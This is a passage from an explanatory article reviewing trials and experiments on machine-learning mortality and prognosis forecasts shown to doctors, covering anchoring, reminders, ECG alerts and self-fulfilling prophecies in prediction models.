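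Newer systems often start from a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from many images before developers adapt it to particular tasks. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted BRAVE, a foundation model for breast cancer, to breast tissue with 57,271 slides and tested it on tasks from diagnosis to prognosis. After they adjusted for routine clinical and pathological findings, higher-risk scores were associated with 8.14 times the hazard of death and 4.79 times the hazard of recurrence or death.

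These ratios suggest that BRAVE detects something relevant to survival that routine assessment misses. They do not show that it reads slides better than pathologists, because a score can add information to a grade and still predict less well than the grade alone. A direct comparison, like the one Wulczyn and colleagues made at Graz, would measure how well BRAVE's score and the pathologists' grades each predict deaths among the same patients.

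## Experiments and trials in which doctors are shown the model's forecast

A forecast helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it. In most of the comparisons so far, doctors did not see the model's forecasts. In a hospital, they see the forecast and have to decide how far to trust it and what to do about it. Researchers have tested how doctors make these decisions, both with written or past cases, where nobody's treatment is at stake, and with patients in care.

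### Written cases and an invented model

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025), Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues gave 51 American oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. For each case, the oncologists estimated life expectancy in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss the patient's wishes for future care. They then reread the case with one added sentence, a forecast from a "predictive algorithm", and answered the same questions.

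The algorithm was fictitious, and the researchers took its forecasts from the Lung Cancer Prognostic Index, a published risk score, after adjusting some of its survival times with advice from five lung cancer specialists. They counted an oncologist's estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of the same forecast. The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to 75.8%, a gain of 20.9 percentage points (confidence interval 13.9 to 27.9). The researchers varied the wording of the forecast at random, and the gain depended on the wording.

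| What the oncologists saw | Estimates counted as accurate |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 54.9% |
| A comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as "a poor prognosis" | 56.8% |
| A range, such as 18 to 24 months | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

The scoring made a large gain almost inevitable. For the patient with a forecast of 18 to 24 months, any estimate from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so an oncologist could give an accurate answer by copying a number from the screen. Those who saw only a comparison had no number to copy, and they improved by 2.0 points. The experiment shows that most oncologists will adopt a number they are given, but not that they would predict real patients' survival better. Christakis and Lamont applied a similar 33% rule to actual survival in Chicago, where even an ideal forecaster would have had trouble getting more than 25% of predictions right.

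The oncologists hardly changed their recommendations. Before seeing a forecast, they recommended a discussion of future care in 81.7% of answers and palliative care in 69.9%. After seeing it, they changed about two of the 153 answers on discussions and one of the 153 on palliative care.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that forecasts don't affect decisions. For the sickest patient, 98% of the oncologists had already recommended a discussion and 94% palliative care, so there was almost no room for an increase. For the healthiest, only 43% had recommended palliative care, but a forecast of 30 to 40 months gives little reason to start it. Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, whatever the forecast. The oncologists had also given their first answers only moments earlier, and Parikh and colleagues suggest that they may have stuck to them.

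### Twelve surgeons and 166 past cases

When an experiment uses real past patients, researchers can compare doctors' forecasts with what happened to those patients. Chen, Tong and Deng (2026) did this with 166 people whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Twelve surgical oncologists estimated each patient's prognosis with and without a machine-learning tool. According to the registry entry, Veeva's *A multi reader multi case controlled clinical trial*, the tool uses random forests and combines clinical, laboratory and genetic data.

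Each of the 12 surgeons assessed all 166 cases twice, once with the tool and once without, for a total of 3,984 assessments. In this crossed design, a pessimistic surgeon or a difficult case affects both sides of the comparison equally. But a surgeon who remembers a case may repeat the earlier answer, so the researchers left five weeks between the two readings to reduce this risk. This gap is called a washout period, a term from drug trials, where the first drug must leave the body before the second is tested.

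The surgeons' AUC for death within three years was 0.091 higher with the tool (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.181). They put about nine more of every 100 pairs of patients in the right order, but the true gain could be close to zero or twice as large. The interval is wide because the thousands of assessments all concern the same 166 patients. Having more surgeons assess these patients would reveal little about how well the tool works for other patients.

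The surgeons also took about 30 seconds less per case (2.53 minutes instead of 3.04) and felt more confident. Junior and mid-level surgeons benefited most, which would be useful in a hospital where they make many of the decisions. But they may have improved just by copying the tool. One would have to compare the assisted surgeons with the tool alone to know whether their judgement added anything.

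### Forecasts during surgery

Periop ORACLE tested forecasts on patients during their operations. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, anaesthesia clinicians in a remote support centre review the records of operations in progress. They rate each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury within seven days on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

*Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which software randomly assigned each patient to have the model's forecasts shown to the clinician or withheld. The display gave a percentage risk for each outcome and listed the facts that contributed most to it. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports the results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians.

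| | Without the model | With the model | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| AUC for kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |
| Agreement with the model on death (weighted kappa) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |

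The clinicians clearly took notice of the forecasts, since their ratings moved towards the model's. But their accuracy, the primary outcome, did not improve significantly. On earlier patients, the model had AUCs of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury. Fritz and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial on the assumption that assisted clinicians would do about as well, but the clinicians did much worse.

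*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a 2026 review, attributes the result to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. Anchoring can only be part of the reason, because agreement with the model rose substantially. The model may have been less accurate during the trial than on earlier patients. The clinicians may also have followed it mainly for low-risk patients, who make up most of the kappa calculation, and overruled it for some of the few who died. A five-point scale also loses some accuracy because it gives many patients the same rating.

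The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Fritz and colleagues had set 0.07 as the smallest gain in AUC that would matter, and both confidence intervals include it. Only 98 patients died, about 49 in each group, which is too few to measure a difference in AUC precisely. The same clinicians reviewed patients both with and without the model. If they learned from it which patients to worry about and applied this in their unassisted reviews, the trial would underestimate the benefit.

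### Forecasts with reminders

More accurate ratings are useful only if they change care. A trial at the University of Pennsylvania measured whether clinicians talked to patients with cancer about their illness and priorities after seeing a forecast. It included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*). The model forecast each patient's risk of death within 180 days. Each week, clinicians received a list of up to six patients with upcoming appointments who had the highest risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, they also got a text message suggesting the conversation, unless they had opted out.

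The trial had a stepped-wedge design. The researchers arranged nine clinics into eight groups, and for the first four weeks none of them received the lists or texts. Two groups then started every four weeks, in random order, until all eight had them from week 17. Every clinic therefore supplied data from before and after its own start. Clinics that started late contributed more of the "before" visits, so simply pooling the visits would be misleading. The myeloma clinic, for example, accounted for 21% of the "before" visits and 5% of the "after" visits. Manz and colleagues adjusted for this imbalance and for changes over time.

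| Visits with a documented conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All patients (primary outcome) | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Patients the model rated high-risk | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| Other patients | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The adjusted increase in documented conversations was 3.3 percentage points for all patients (confidence interval 2.3 to 4.5) and 11.6 points for high-risk patients (8.2 to 15.5). Clinicians' behavior clearly changed, although about 85% of visits by high-risk patients still led to no documented conversation.

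The forecasts may not explain most of the increase. Clinicians also received the text messages and a revised weekly email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'. The comparison is unlikely to explain the increase, because clinicians had been getting similar emails for about a year before the trial. But the trial can't separate the effects of the lists and the text messages, because they arrived together. Of the 632 conversations after the start, 328 were with patients the model had not rated high-risk. Manz and colleagues think clinicians had got used to considering the risk of death for all their patients.

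Reminders about everyone with metastatic cancer might have worked just as well. Researchers could test this by sending the same number of reminders to two sets of clinics, using the model to choose the patients in one set and a simple rule in the other.

In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported the trial's results at 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients. The conversation rate for high-risk patients, 13.5%, was still well above its starting level of 3.4%. Among patients who died, 7.5% had received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days, down from 10.4% before the nudges began. Hospital deaths, intensive care in the last month, hospice enrolment and time in hospice did not change significantly.

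The fall in late treatment is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.25, which would mean the programme cut the odds of late treatment by three-quarters. The raw figures give a ratio of about 0.70. Only 24 patients in the "before" group had received late treatment, so the adjustment is based on little data. The adjusted ratios for high-risk patients (0.37) and for the others (0.84) were both closer to 1 than the overall figure. From week 17, there were no control clinics left, and the follow-up ran into the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, which such conversations are meant to improve.

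### An alert that may have saved lives

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a neural network that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to forecast death. The trial included 15,965 patients under 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. The researchers randomly assigned patients to usual care or to a group whose physicians received the network's report, with a warning if the patient's risk score was above that of 95% of a reference population. About 10% of emergency and ward patients exceeded this threshold.

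The primary outcome was death from any cause within 90 days. In the alert group 3.6% of patients died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the benefit is real, the system prevented about one death for every 140 patients. But the confidence interval includes reductions in the hazard of death from 1% to 30%.

The other results are consistent with the alerts having worked. The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (a hazard ratio of 0.69), the only ones whose physicians would have received a warning. These patients also got more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. Their rate of cardiac death was 0.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, but this difference probably exaggerates the effect because it is based on few deaths: roughly two and 19, with about 800 high-risk patients in each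 group.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. The alerts may have worked partly by shifting care away from the control group, since the two groups shared physicians and probably intensive care beds. If a patient got the last free bed because of an alert, someone in the control group may have gone without. In that case, the benefit would be smaller if every patient had the system. Several of the researchers may also profit from the algorithm, which their institution has licensed to a computer company.

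The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, counts 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI, none of which had reducing deaths as its primary goal. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, includes no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a 2025 trial of a related system, with less encouraging results. A network read hospital patients' ECGs for signs of a low ejection fraction, which doctors can confirm with an ultrasound scan of the heart. About as many patients had the scan with the system (17.1%) as without it (17.3%), and the rates were also similar among patients the network rated high-risk. The death rate was 4.3% with the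 system and 4.5% without it, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). Since the system didn't lead doctors to order more scans, there was little reason to expect fewer deaths.

### Why doctors may not act on a good forecast

A forecast changes a decision only if it moves the doctor's estimate across the threshold at which she would act. Suppose a doctor refers patients to palliative care when their risk of dying within a year is at least 20%. She estimates one patient's risk at 30%, and the model correctly estimates it at 60%. The forecast corrects a large error, but she would have referred the patient anyway. A model can therefore make a doctor much more accurate on average without changing many decisions. The patients who can benefit are those she would have placed on the wrong side of the threshold.

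Sometimes no action would help, or nobody has decided how to act on the forecast. A Danish project agreed on the response in advance. Its model sorted patients having bowel cancer surgery into four groups by their risk of dying within a year, and each group received a set package of care around the operation, more intensive for those at higher risk. According to *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, a 2026 review, 19.1% of the 194 patients treated this way had severe complications, compared with 28.0% under standard care. The project compared patients before and after the change rather than randomising them, so other improvements at the hospital could explain some or all of the difference. Even if the new care caused it, the packages might have worked as well with a simpler way of assigning patients to them.

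Doctors may also distrust a forecast they can't explain. In the lung cancer experiment, they named the algorithm as the main basis for their estimate in only 19.6% of answers. Parikh and colleagues recommend explaining forecasts to doctors, though their experiment did not test this. Periop ORACLE's display listed the main reasons for each forecast, but the clinicians' accuracy did not clearly improve.

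Too much trust is also a risk, because some forecasts are wrong. In the lung cancer experiment, every forecast was correct by definition, so trusting it could only help. About 55% of the oncologists' estimates were accurate without a forecast, and 82% were accurate after they saw a range in months. If a wrong range would have cut accuracy to 20%, for example, seeing forecasts would have improved the oncologists' overall accuracy only if more than about 56% of the forecasts were right.

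Parikh and colleagues cite research in which radiologists did worse after seeing inaccurate AI predictions, and other work in which radiologists gave their own judgement too much weight even though the AI was accurate. Telling doctors to trust models more would reduce the second error but increase the first. Doctors need to know when a particular model tends to be wrong, which they cannot learn from its overall AUC.

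### When a forecast makes itself come true

A doctor who acts on an accurate forecast can still harm the patient. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours get the worst forecasts, but their tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the people it would have helped.

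Suppose the centre has 1,000 such patients and used to give all of them radiotherapy. Radiotherapy doesn't help patients with slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% in patients with fast-growing ones.

| Tumour | Patients | Forecast survival | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the centre follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 60% | 300 | 300 |
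| Fast-growing | 500 | 40% | 200 | 100 |

The new policy causes 100 more deaths within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Because the model gives only two different forecasts, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Under the old policy, both were 60%. Under the new policy, sensitivity is 67% (400 of 600 deaths) and specificity is 75% (300 of 400 survivors). The AUC rises because the patients with poor forecasts now do even worse, which makes them easier to tell apart from the others.

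A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model forecast 200 survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours and only 100 survived. But the centre could easily conclude that the model was too optimistic and lower the forecast for these patients to 20%. The updated model would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71, and would seem to justify the policy even more strongly. The centre no longer gives radiotherapy to anyone with a fast-growing tumour, so its new records contain no treated patients with these tumours whose survival could reveal the mistake.

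The opposite can happen when doctors give extra treatment to patients with poor forecasts. If the treatment works, fewer of those patients die and the model's AUC falls, as the pathologist's AUC did in the example of extra treatment for high-grade tumours. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might stop using a model that was saving lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the situation they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes. Either the doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. Good calibration in both periods is therefore not evidence that a model is useful for choosing treatment.

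The paper's proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the paper's simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling forecasts with ordinary treatment effects. Doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients they expect to do badly. This is right if the treatment is futile for those patients, but a forecast of poor survival does not show that it is. To judge that, doctors need an estimate of how long the patient would live with and without the treatment.

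Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model by giving it to a randomly chosen group of caregivers, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Randomising caregivers stops doctors from applying what they learn from the model to control patients, a problem that may have occurred in Periop ORACLE. However, such a trial usually needs more patients than one that randomises individual patients.

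A control group is also the best place to check the forecasts' accuracy. If the Taiwanese alerts prevented deaths among high-risk patients, the network's forecasts would look less accurate in the alert group than in the control group, where physicians did not see them.
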